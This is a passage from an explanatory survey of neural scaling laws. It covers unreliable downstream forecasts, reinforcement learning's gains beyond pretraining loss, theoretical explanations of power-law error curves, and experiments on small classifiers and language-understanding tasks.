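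Scaling laws look less reliable across a broader set of tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results for 46 language tasks to see whether performance, suitably transformed, followed a straight line against pretraining loss. It did for 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance improved suddenly, went up and then down, got worse with scale, or showed no clear trend.

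The trends also depended on experimental details. Lourie and colleagues found that switching the text used to measure loss could change which of two training corpora looked better for a given task. Research groups sometimes got differently shaped curves for the same task because they had set up the experiment differently. A trend fitted in one set-up therefore may not hold in another.

The 39% describes these models and tasks, not forecasting in general. The models were small by current standards, and a small model may be guessing on a hard test, which produces a flat or noisy line that is no guide to how larger models will perform. The figure also depends on which tasks the original researchers included. Still, a developer with only small models has the same limited evidence, and on most of these tasks a straight-line forecast from it would have been unreliable.

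### What reinforcement learning adds

A second gap between loss and ability has grown since 2024. Companies measure pretraining loss when the network has only learned to predict text, and then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. A model can learn this way to reason at length and check its work before answering, but the pretraining loss does not reflect these improvements because it was measured before them.

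GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest example. The table's losses and first set of scores come from Kaplan's post, as summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that combines the results of many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score given by Kaplan | Epoch's index |
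|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss changed by 0.002 while the score rose by about 20 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but a clearly worse score, with Epoch's uncertainty ranges at 131–139 for GPT-4.5 and 144–149 for o3. Anthropic also saw scores rise with little change in loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

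The contrast is larger over a longer period. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, loss fell by 0.08 and the score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 7 points. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the score rose by 26 points although loss barely changed. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, during the years when OpenAI's loss was almost flat.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that reinforcement learning changed within the same few months that models began to write out their reasoning and use more compute when answering, which makes the causes of the acceleration hard to separate. One of the four measures in that analysis, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a coding test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on working under such limits, which may be why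 progress there didn't speed up.

Ivanov estimated how much of the recent progress in reasoning models can't be explained by lower loss. He used 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and the loss of the network it was built on. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (his range is 35% to 75%) came from something other than lower loss. The release date stands in for everything else that improved, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' private models. The other half of the progress accompanied falling loss, and loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores,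 so loss is still a useful predictor when combined with other variables.

Pretraining loss would be less useful as a legal or industry limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never writes the letter Z might be extremely capable, yet its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives some of the true tokens zero probability. They still support a limit as one measure among several. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained networks are already good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, even permanently stopping loss from falling would not firmly cap ability.

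### Missing forecasts and doubts about scaling

No scaling law yet predicts which abilities a model will have at a given loss, the prediction that a strong form of the scaling hypothesis most needs. When OpenAI published its curve, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, according to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

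The best-known doubts about scaling date from 2025, when OpenAI's loss had hardly changed for two years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly one of scaling's main advocates, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that an age of research was returning. He argued that pretraining would run out of data and that another hundredfold increase in scale would help but not transform everything. He also thought that models generalise far worse than people, a problem that more of the same training might not fix.

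Sara Hooker, who previously led Cohere's research lab, made a more detailed case in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). She argued that the link between training compute and performance is loose and changing, since small recent models often beat much larger old ones. In Epoch's figures, for example, Llama 3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, scores 117 and the older Falcon-180B scores 111, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Meta trained Llama on about four times as many tokens, but that can't fully explain the result, because the refitted Chinchilla formula still predicts a lower loss for Falcon. The smaller model probably benefited from something the formula leaves out, such as better text or better training after pretraining.

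Results in 2026 went against the more pessimistic reading of these arguments. The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall faster than at any time in the published record, and Anthropic's newest model improved sharply in both loss and ability. Proponents of scaling had been right to expect that pretraining by next-token prediction, the method behind GPT-3, would keep yielding gains.

The year's evidence better supported the narrower claim that compute alone doesn't drive progress. Most of the new Claude models took less compute than many people assumed, and reinforcement learning produced much of their gain in ability. Sutskever had said that research would matter more again, and it apparently did, according to Anthropic's account of its training runs.

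## Why should error fall as a power law at all?

Scaling-law forecasts extrapolate fitted curves, and a good fit on one kind of task is no reason to expect the same shape on another. Several theories attempt to explain the shape. In the classical case, a model has a fixed number of parameters, and the error in each parameter estimate shrinks as 1/√D, where D is the number of training examples. Cross-entropy is flat at its minimum, so the excess loss above that minimum grows with the square of the estimation error and falls as 1/D, a power law with exponent 1. For a well-behaved model with k parameters, the excess loss is about k/(2D) nats, or about 0.001 nats with two parameters and 1,000 examples.

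It is unclear why language models improve so much more slowly. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, conjectures that real data must be unboundedly complex, so no finite model can capture all of it. The theories differ on the cause of the slowness and in their predictions for a task as simple as the two-class problem on x.

### Cutting the inputs into smaller pieces

Sharma and Kaplan (2022), in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, give a geometric argument. Suppose a network approximates a smooth curve over the interval from 0 to 1 by cutting the interval into N equal pieces and using one constant value on each. Each piece has length 1/N, so the constant is off by an amount proportional to 1/N, and the squared error is proportional to 1/N². If the network instead uses a sloping line on each piece, as networks built from the common ReLU units do, the only remaining error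 comes from the curvature. That error is proportional to 1/N², so the squared error is proportional to 1/N⁴.

With two input variables, the N pieces are squares with side 1/√N, and with d variables they are cubes with side N^(−1/d). The squared error then scales as N^(−4/d). Cross-entropy behaves like squared error near its minimum, so the predicted exponent is about 4/d for both.

Here d is the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the data vary, which can be far smaller than the number of raw inputs. Photographs of one cup from different angles contain thousands of pixels but vary in only a few ways. Together they form a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, in the space of possible images. On this theory, OpenAI's exponent of 0.076 for language corresponds to a d of about 53, and an exponent of 0.5 for image classification corresponds to a d of 8.

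Sharma and Kaplan tested the idea by measuring d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in a network's last hidden layer. When a student network learned to copy a randomly generated teacher network, the measured dimension agreed with the exponent. For GPT-type language models the measurement was so uncertain that it gave only a lower bound on d, which makes language a weak test of the theory.

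With one variable, the exponent is 4, so doubling N divides the loss by 16, and about 19% more parameters halve it. The x problem is even easier because the probability of class A is a straight line, which a single sloping piece fits exactly. (A network that produces its probabilities through a softmax has to fit the curve ln(x/(1 − x)) instead, which is smooth except near the two ends.) The approximation error should therefore be negligible even for a tiny network, and extra parameters should improve almost nothing.

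That argument covers only network size, with unlimited data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends it to four regimes, depending on which resource grows and which is scarce.

| Regime | Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution-limited, in data | Very large network, growing dataset | Proportional to 1/d |
| Resolution-limited, in parameters | Practically unlimited data, growing network | Proportional to 1/d |
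| Variance-limited, in data | Fixed network, dataset growing far beyond it | 1 |
| Variance-limited, in width | Fixed dataset, network growing ever wider | 1 in width, about 1/2 in parameters |

In the resolution-limited regimes, error falls as the network divides the manifold more finely. The distance from a new input to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so more data makes the division finer, just as more parameters do. In the variance-limited regimes, the network approaches a limit, and the variance of its random fluctuations around that limit falls as 1/D or 1/width.

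The theorem for the first regime does not cover noisy tasks, because it assumes that the network fits every training label and that the labels are an exact, smooth function of the inputs. On the x problem, one label in five at x = 0.8 is a B, so a network that fits every label is fitting noise. In the last regime, the power law describes the distance between the network and an infinitely wide one trained on the same dataset. Nothing in the argument guarantees that the infinitely wide network predicts well.

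Bahri and colleagues also changed the tasks. Merging the classes of an image dataset into broader ones did not change the exponent, but switching to different images or adding noise to them changed it a lot. This fits a theory in which the geometry of the inputs sets the exponent. It also suggests that reducing a task to two classes does not by itself make it simpler in the way that affects the exponent. Their evidence for the exact relation is mixed. The teacher–student networks followed the line 4/d closely as data grew, but image classifiers on standard datasets did not clearly do so.

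### Many separate patterns, most of them rare

Another group of theories models the task as a long list of separate things to learn instead of using smooth geometry. In Hutter's version, which is the simplest, inputs are discrete items, such as words, and item i appears with probability θᵢ. Each item has one fixed label. The learner memorises the label of every item it sees, so it can make mistakes only on items it hasn't seen.

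The chance that the next item is i, and that none of the n earlier examples was i, is θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all items gives the probability of meeting something new. If there are two classes and the learner guesses between them on new items, it is right half the time, and its error rate is

error(n) = ½ × Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

Suppose first that there are ten items, all equally likely. Each θᵢ is 0.1, the sum is 0.9ⁿ, and the error is 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ. The error falls exponentially, so about seven more examples halve it, however low it already is.

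Now suppose there are infinitely many items, and item i has probability 1/(i(i + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. This is a Zipf distribution, in which frequency falls as a power of rank, here roughly as 1/i². After n examples, the learner has seen most items with a probability above 1/n and missed most of the rarer ones. The missed items are those beyond about rank √n, and together they make up about 1/√n of all cases. The error therefore falls as n^(−1/2), and halving it always takes four times as much data.

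| Examples seen | Error, ten equally likely items | Error, Zipf-distributed items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.174 | 0.134 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.062 |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.014 |
| 30,000 | practically zero | 0.003 |

The Zipf learner is ahead after ten examples because one item accounts for half of all cases. But it needs about 30,000 examples to reach the error the other learner reaches with 50. Both learners use the same algorithm, so the whole difference comes from the distribution of the inputs.

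In general, if frequency falls as i^(−(α+1)), the error falls with exponent α/(1 + α). With α = 0.1 this is 0.091, close to the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for language-model data. But the power law holds only while there are rare items left to learn. Hutter computed the error curve for classifying the first 20,469 words of a book and found a reasonable power law at moderate sample sizes. With more data, the error fell faster, because the book contains only finitely many different words.

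The model needs two changes to describe the x problem. A continuous x never repeats exactly, so the learner has to treat nearby values as the same item, for instance by dividing the interval into ten cells. The labels are also noisy, so one example per cell is no longer enough, and the learner has to estimate the share of As in each cell. Hutter shows that such noise turns the exponential into a 1/n law for squared error, even when the number of items is finite. With ten cells, the mean squared error of the estimated shares is about 1.7/n. The cells add a fixed error of about 0.0008 because x varies within each cell. The two errors are equal at about 2,000 examples, and after that more data helps little unless the learner also narrows the cells.

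Hutter calls the memoriser "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning because it cannot generalise from one item to another, and he doesn't know whether the formula α/(1 + α) holds outside it. Michaud and colleagues proposed a version closer to neural networks, which *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) summarises and develops. They conjecture that a task such as predicting text breaks down into discrete skills, or quanta, and that a network learns them in order of how often they are useful. If learning the k-th quantum lowers the loss by an amount proportional to k^(−(α+1)), then after a network has learned the first n quanta, the remaining loss is proportional to n^(−α). If each quantum takes the same number of parameters, the loss falls as N^(−α), where N is the total number of parameters.

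A smooth curve for total error can therefore hide abrupt changes in individual skills. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes one such change in data generated by rules nested inside other rules. The learning curve for one such hierarchy is S-shaped, and the number of examples needed before the error drops grows exponentially with the number of levels. A power law can appear when a task contains many patterns of very different frequency, but we have no reason to expect one when the task contains only a single pattern.

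Brill explains why skills should have power-law frequencies using percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies how randomly placed links form clusters. He treats the possible inputs as points on a lattice and links two neighbouring points if the same function gives the right answer at both. When links are scarce, the points form many separate clusters. At a critical density of links, the sizes of the clusters follow a power law, and each cluster acts as one quantum. Above that density, a single giant cluster dominates, so one function covers most of the data, and the problem becomes the one that Sharma and Kaplan describe.

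This is an attractive way to join the two theories, but its exponents do not yet match those of language models. At the critical density and in six or more dimensions, the model gives α = 1, and so an exponent of 1/2 for data. Brill notes that measured exponents are often around 0.1. He counts a network's size in independent degrees of freedom and leaves open how these relate to the network's parameters.

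The x problem resembles the giant cluster because one rule covers every input, so Brill's framework would assign it to the steep, one-dimensional case. Even that case fits only loosely, because his model assumes that the representation of the inputs is unrelated to the structure of the task, whereas in the x problem the input is the quantity the answer depends on.

### A power law from the softmax

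Two groups argued in early 2026 that loss can follow a power law even if the data contain no power law. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the power law in the loss to the softmax, the function at the end of most classifiers and language models that turns a list of scores into probabilities. The softmax raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of them all. No finite scores can produce a probability of exactly 1, so a network that has to be almost certain must make its scores very large.

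The derivation goes as follows. Suppose the right answer is nearly certain for most inputs, so that the target distributions are peaked, and let β be the typical size of the network's scores. The network is still unsure where the two leading answers are close rivals, with a gap that is small compared with 1/β. If such near-ties are neither absent nor unusually common, the share of inputs affected is proportional to 1/β, and so is the excess loss. The slope of the loss with respect to β is then proportional to 1/β². Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes β at a rate proportional to that slope:

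dβ/dt ∝ 1/β², so β ∝ t^(1/3) and excess loss ∝ t^(−1/3)

Here t is training time, counted in steps and weighted by the learning rate. As the scores grow, the loss falls but its slope also flattens, so each further gain takes longer. When the network sees each example once and the learning rate stays constant, t is proportional to the amount of data D, so the same exponent applies to D.

Liu and colleagues found this behaviour in a one-layer network with 128 outputs and in a small network that classified handwritten digits. Classifying digits is easy by modern standards, and the labels are almost free of noise. The theory therefore allows a power law in training time on a simple task, provided that the answers are clear-cut. Language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters also had exponents close to 1/3, measured from copies saved during training. Contrary to the simple derivation,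 the models' scores eventually stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues suspect that the parameters were changing direction rather than size, but they cannot yet derive the exponent for that case.

Noisy two-class labels violate the condition that the targets be peaked. At x = 0.8 the correct probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, which require a gap of only ln 4, or about 1.4, between the two scores. The gap is below 3.7 for 95% of values of x, whereas a probability of 0.9999 requires a gap of 9.2. A network that sees fresh examples soon reaches these modest gaps, and larger ones would make it overconfident. Training therefore has almost none of the long stretch that the one-third law needs, in which the scores are already large but still far below their targets. For flat targets, Liu and colleagues derive that the loss is quadratic around its minimum and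 that training converges exponentially in time. The same should hold approximately for most of the x problem, leaving the 1/D error from the finite sample as the slower part.

This changes with repeated passes over a small dataset. Each training label is either A or B, so the targets in the sample are peaked even though the underlying distribution is not. A network large enough to fit individual points can therefore keep raising its scores towards certainty.

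In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) extend the result to a general claim about language models. They add two terms to the loss. One is proportional to 1 over the network's width, because the network stores more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere. The other is proportional to 1 over its depth, because successive layers average out each other's errors. With the best ratio of width to depth, the two terms combine into an exponent of 1/3 for parameters, and the best split of compute then gives an exponent of 1/6 for compute. Chinchilla's data exponents, 0.28 in the original fit and 0.37 in the refit, lie on either side of 1/3. According to Liu and Gore, changing the data or the architecture mostly changes the coefficients of the power laws, not their exponents.

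### Fixed exponents or exponents from the data?

Loss can fall as a power law even when the data contain no power law, as Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) showed in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*. They built a random graph of 8,192 points and about 53,000 links and let a walker move along it, choosing among the links at each point with equal probability. Neither the graph nor the walk contains a power law. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the walker's next step, and the loss fell as a power law with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves fitted worse, with squared errors about 7 times as large for parameters and 24 times as large for data.

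A program that counts the walker's moves and predicts from the observed frequencies would have a data exponent of 1, the classical value. The transformers improved more slowly, so a neural network may not match the rate of a simple statistical method even when the task amounts to filling in a table of probabilities.

Barkeshli and colleagues then trained networks on increasingly simplified text, from the output of small language models down to text that preserves only how often one token follows another. The exponent for parameters shifted steadily as the text became simpler, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. These experiments support Liu and Gore's claim that power laws can arise without power-law data, but count against the stronger claim that the exponents are fixed.

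Unlike Liu and Gore, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) derive the exponent for data from measured statistics of language. Liu and Gore report the resulting prediction as 0.14 to 0.19. With exponents in that range, halving the part of the loss due to limited data would require about 40 to 140 times as much text, compared with eight times as much for an exponent of 1/3.

The camps also disagree about what happens if the data change. If the exponent comes from the statistics of language, a corpus with a different mix of common and rare patterns should change the slope of the curve. If it comes from the softmax, the new corpus should raise or lower the curve without changing its slope. Liu and Gore suspect that training is limited by the number of steps and not by the supply of new text, so reusing a sufficiently large and varied corpus should keep lowering the loss, but in Hutter's model a repeated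 example adds nothing because the memoriser has already stored it.

Liu and Gore suggest that both sides may be right about different stages of training. Early on, a network's predictions are spread out, the softmax matters less, and the loss follows the smaller exponents. Later the predictions become peaked and the exponent rises towards 1/3. The language-model measurements are compatible with this but do not settle it. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving the irreducible loss out of a fit can make an exponent look less than half its true size, so the low figures from early studies are doubtful evidence for either side. Liu and Gore also allow for other classes of task with their own exponents, and do not yet know where the boundaries between classes lie. Until they do, they can assign any result that doesn't fit to another class, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

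The dispute has little effect on the x problem, which has no long list of rare patterns and few peaked targets. Both approaches imply fast learning, with little for scale to improve.

### What a larger network learns that a smaller one misses

Most of these theories explain how quickly loss falls, but not which parts of the data a small network gets wrong. *Why Larger Models Learn More* addresses that question, starting from the scaling formula. Even with unlimited data, a network of N parameters keeps the loss term A/N^α. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, a network of 1 billion parameters would stay 0.36 nats above the irreducible loss however much text it was trained on, while Chinchilla is 0.16 nats above it. By the same formula, no network with fewer than about 10 billion parameters could match Chinchilla. The paper misquotes Chinchilla's exponents, but the argument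 also works with the correct values. The argument assumes that the formula holds far beyond the measured range.

To find out what the small network misses, the team built an artificial mixture of 32 regression tasks, in which the network predicts numbers rather than classes. Task frequency fell as a power of rank, so some tasks came up often and others rarely. Each task depended on a series of features of decreasing importance. The network had a shared layer of N neurons, which could represent N features in total, and a separate output for each task. It could have learned any of the tasks if trained on that task alone.

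The team proved that the best possible network keeps the N features with the highest utility, defined as the frequency of the task multiplied by the importance of the feature. Suppose, for example, that one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and that each task has five features with importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. The utilities for the common task are 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. The best network with four neurons therefore uses all of them for the common task. The rare task gets only the fifth neuron, even though a single neuron would have been enough to start on it.

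Trained networks followed this prediction. Wider networks did better mainly on the rare tasks, including one that supplied only 0.25% of the examples. The networks trained for 100,000 steps on fresh samples, and training ten times longer brought no further improvement, so the small ones were not merely undertrained. Making a task more frequent should help in the same way as enlarging the network, and the paper suggests that this may sometimes take fewer resources.

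In a second experiment, the team studied how networks lose rare tasks. They withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps, then supplied the missed examples in one batch so that its overall frequency stayed the same. After each batch, a narrow network briefly picked up the task, then lost it as updates from the common tasks overwrote the same neurons. A wide network had already learned the common tasks well enough that they produced only weak updates, so it kept most of what it had learned about the rare task and could build on it the next time.

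The effect also appeared in language models. The team trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, with two invented tasks inserted at controlled rates. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was a form of addition with arbitrary symbols. Only the larger models learned the tasks at low frequencies, and they also answered correctly on pairs they had never seen, so they had not just memorised the examples. This is good evidence that the mechanism operates outside the artificial mixture, though the team tested only two inserted tasks. It presents its account as one explanation among several, and differences in what networks can represent and how efficiently they use data may also matter.

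With only one task, as in the x problem, no other task competes for the neurons, so the theory predicts no gain from a larger network. It also gives no reason to expect one to do worse, but its proofs assume exact targets and unlimited fresh samples, so spare neurons have no noise to fit.

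## What do scaling curves look like on small and easy tasks?

On an easy classification task, the error rate can fall much faster than a language model's loss, sometimes exponentially, because a classifier can give the best answer without estimating the exact probabilities. On the x problem, it only has to determine which side of 0.5 an input is on. Statistical theory gives the best possible rates. Experiments with small networks produce less regular curves, with changing slopes and flat stretches that can have several causes.

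### Why error can fall faster than loss

Suppose every input is at x = 0.8, where four in five labels are A, and a learner estimates the share of As from n examples. Its excess loss is roughly 1/(2n) nats, the classical rate for one parameter, or about 0.045 with 11 examples and 0.01 with 51. But the learner only needs to see more As than Bs to give the best answer, A. The chance that Bs outnumber As is 1.2% with 11 examples and less than one in a million with 51.

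It is harder to tell which class is more likely when x is closer to 0.5, but choosing the less likely class there adds less to the error rate. Answering B at x = 0.8 raises the error rate at that point from 20% to 80%, while answering B at x = 0.51 raises it only from 49% to 51%. In general, if p(x) is the probability of class A, choosing the less likely class at x adds |2p(x) − 1| to the error rate there. A classifier that switches from B to A at 0.6 instead of 0.5 gives the less likely answer for a tenth of all inputs, but its overall error rate rises by only one percentage point.

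The speed of learning therefore depends on how many inputs lie near the boundary. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, express this as a margin condition. For every t > 0,

P(0 < |p(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^m

In words, the share of inputs whose probability is within t of one half must shrink at least as fast as t^m. A larger m means fewer doubtful inputs. On the x problem the share is 2t, so m = 1. If the inputs are spread fairly evenly over d dimensions, and p has smoothness s (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), some classifiers have an excess error that falls at least as fast as

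n^(−s(1 + m)/(2s + d))

With d = 1 and m = 1, the exponent is 2/3 for s = 1 and 4/5 for s = 2, and it approaches 1 as s grows. A straight line is as smooth as a function can be, so the excess error on the x problem can fall about as fast as 1/n. Audibert and Tsybakov also show that the excess error can't fall faster than that in this setting if p crosses one half in the middle of the inputs, as it does at x = 0.5.

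If p stays at least a fixed distance from one half, the excess error can fall exponentially. This would happen on the x problem if no inputs lay between 0.4 and 0.6, because a cut anywhere in that gap would be perfect.

The classifiers in these proofs estimate p(x) and predict the more likely class, as neural classifiers do. But a network that has fitted every noisy label has a poor estimate of p(x), so the rates are attainable, but a given network may not achieve them.

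### Three rates for noise-free tasks

When labels contain no noise, the possibilities are simpler. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, consider a learner that knows a set of candidate rules, at least one of which has an error rate of zero or as close to zero as desired. They prove that, for any set of three or more rules, the best learning curve the learner can be sure of takes one of three forms:

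- The error falls exponentially. This is true of any finite set of rules, since each wrong rule soon contradicts an example.
- The error falls as 1/n. This is true of rules that cut the real line at any point and give one label on each side.
- The error goes to zero, but with no guaranteed speed. This is true if every possible rule is a candidate.

A guessing game separates the exponential case from the other two. A questioner names an input, and an opponent chooses its label. Exponential learning is impossible if, whichever labels the opponent chooses, the questioner can always find another input on which the rules that fit the labels so far disagree. With cuts on the real line, the questioner can halve the remaining interval forever. If cuts can fall only at 1, 2, 3 and so on, learning is exponential, because only finitely many positions remain once the opponent places the cut below some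 number.

*Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends the result to any fixed number of classes. The small exponents for text and photographs are compatible with the slowest case. Hutter's memoriser also belongs there, because it faces every possible labelling of infinitely many items. Bousquet and colleagues also warn that fitting all the training data does not guarantee the best rate. For some sets of rules, a learner that picks a rule merely because it fits the data can be arbitrarily slow, even though exponentially fast learning is possible.

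The 1/n rate is easy to derive when a single cutoff between 0 and 1 separates two classes. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over that interval, and every input above the cutoff is an A and every input below it is a B. After n examples, the cutoff could be anywhere between the highest B and the lowest A, each of which is about 1/n away from it on average. If the learner guesses the midpoint, its error is half the difference between these two distances. The distances are nearly independent and exponentially distributed, so they differ by about 1/n on average, and the expected error is about 1/(2n), or 1% with 50 examples and 0.1% with 500. Always guessing the highest B would double the error without changing the exponent.

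Neural networks can produce similarly steep curves when the labels are exact. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression*, Čadež and Kim (2025) trained networks to recover three physical constants from simulated images of a magnetic crystal. As the training set grew from 224 to 114,688 images, the squared error fell with exponents of roughly 1 to 2. Because this was a regression task, these exponents aren't directly comparable with those for error rates.

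### Ninety small networks on CIFAR-100

Classifying even small photographs is much harder than finding a cut on a line. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) trained 90 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels in 100 classes. They used eight widths of a plain convolutional network and ten of MobileNetV2, a design meant to run efficiently on small devices. They trained each width five times from different random starts, and each run lasted 200 passes through the data without early stopping.

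The test error fell roughly as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.156 for the plain network and 0.106 for MobileNetV2. Doubling the parameters therefore lowered the error by about 10% for the plain network and 7% for MobileNetV2.

| Design | Parameters | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22,000 | 41.7% | 0.013 |
| Plain | 1.2 million | 71.8% | 0.110 |
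| Plain | 4.7 million | 75.3% | 0.082 |
| MobileNetV2 | 214,000 | 51.9% | 0.016 |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0 million | 70.0% | 0.059 |
| MobileNetV2 | 19.8 million | 70.2% | 0.072 |

The exponent changes with model size, which these averages don't show. Measured between neighbouring sizes, the plain network's exponent fell from 0.23 to about 0.10 and stayed there over the last few steps. MobileNetV2's exponent ended at 0.006. Going from 9.0 to 19.8 million parameters raised accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points, too little to distinguish from the variation between runs.

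The plain network with 4.7 million parameters beat the MobileNetV2 with 19.8 million by five points. Alnemari and colleagues point out that a comparison at equal size is fairer. At about 2.5 million parameters, the plain design still led, with 73.8% against 67.0%. Design mattered more here than a fourfold difference in size, whereas in OpenAI's language models the shape of a transformer had mattered little at a fixed size.

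Alnemari and colleagues also report that size changes which images a network gets wrong. The smallest and largest plain networks both missed only 35% of the images that at least one of them missed. But this overlap is low mostly because the small network made many more errors. The figures imply that the large network missed about 2,470 test images and that the small one got only about 320 of those right. By comparison, two of the smallest networks with different random starts each missed about 1,000 images that the other got right.

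The evidence that errors shift between classes is stronger. Accuracy on the five hardest classes rose from 10% to 53% as the plain network grew, while accuracy on the five easiest rose from 78% to 94%. All the classes were equally common, so a small network fails to learn difficult patterns as well as the rare ones studied in *Why Larger Models Learn More*.

The last column of the table measures the gap between a network's average confidence and its accuracy. The smallest networks had the smallest gaps. The plain network with 1.2 million parameters averaged 83% confidence but only 72% accuracy. The smallest plain network averaged 42.5% confidence and 41.7% accuracy, and Alnemari and colleagues caution that its low score mostly reflects this overall match. Its confidence on any particular image may be less reliable than the score suggests.

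Both exponents are larger than OpenAI's 0.076 for language models, but Alnemari and colleagues warn against comparing them directly because OpenAI's is for loss and these are for error rate. They also recorded loss on the training data, where the plain network's exponent was 0.84, five times its exponent for test error. They tested eight or ten sizes of each design, which is too few to distinguish a power law from other smooth curves.

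### Small language models on nine tasks

Whether a power law appears also depends on the task. Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022, *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*) pretrained small transformers, with as few as about 10,000 parameters, on Wikipedia and then trained each one further on nine language-understanding tasks. Pretraining loss followed a power law almost perfectly. For each of the nine tasks, they fitted a line on a log-log plot to the shortfall from a perfect score, then used the line to predict the score of a network with 85 million parameters.

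| Task | Training examples | Fit (R²) | Exponent | Error of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (find the answer in a passage) | 87,599 | 0.998 | 0.22 | 1.4% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 98,175 | 0.971 | 0.07 | 2.6% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 104,743 | 0.965 | 0.14 | 1.3% |
| SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 67,349 | 0.951 | 0.10 | 0.2% |
| RACE (multiple-choice reading test) | 87,866 | 0.916 | 0.06 | 9.2% |
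| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 8,551 | 0.845 | 0.03 | 17.5% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (some questions have no answer) | 130,319 | 0.797 | 0.08 | 11.7% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 3,668 | 0.763 | 0.06 | 4.9% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 9,427 | 0.749 | 0.03 | 0.9% |

All three tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples had a poor fit. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that the fit depends on the amount of data and on how closely the task resembles predicting missing words. Nine tasks are too few to separate these explanations. Some tasks also seem to need a network of a minimum size. On MRPC, only networks with at least four layers did significantly better than chance.

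R² can mislead when a curve is nearly flat. It compares the fitted line with a constant, so a low value can mean that there was little improvement to explain. On BoolQ, scores didn't rise steadily with network size, yet the prediction was off by less than 1% because all the networks scored about the same, not far above the 62% they would get by always giving the more common answer.

Training settings affected the curves too. Small networks did worse than they could have when trained with settings chosen for a large network. On SQuAD 1.1, this raised the exponent from 0.22 to 0.30 and made the forecast for larger networks too optimistic. Ivgi and colleagues did not fit the loss on these tasks, because one confidently wrong answer on the test set can raise the average loss while the score is still improving.

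Later studies, such as the one by Lourie and colleagues, have also had mixed results. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the variety of curve shapes as a major obstacle to forecasting. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), pretraining loss predicts ability more consistently than size or compute does, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. A small classifier trained from scratch has no pretraining loss, so this measure can't be used for it.

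*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared small transformers trained on labelled examples with large language models given only a prompt, on tasks with a fixed set of labels. The small models were more accurate on AG News, where the task is to sort news stories by topic. On DBpedia, where scores were near the maximum, the small models reached that level at a fraction of the cost. The paper concludes that extra parameters bring only marginal gains once a model's capacity far exceeds what the task needs. But only the small models had trained on the task's labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

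### Curves with more than one slope

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula for curves whose slope changes. With one break it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

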